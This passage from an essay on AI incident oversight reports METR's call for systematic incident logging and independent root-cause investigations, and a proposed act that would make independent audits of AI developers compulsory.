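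None of this helps if a company invites no outside investigators. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits compulsory. A legal duty would strengthen investigators' negotiating position and give them less reason to worry about being invited back.
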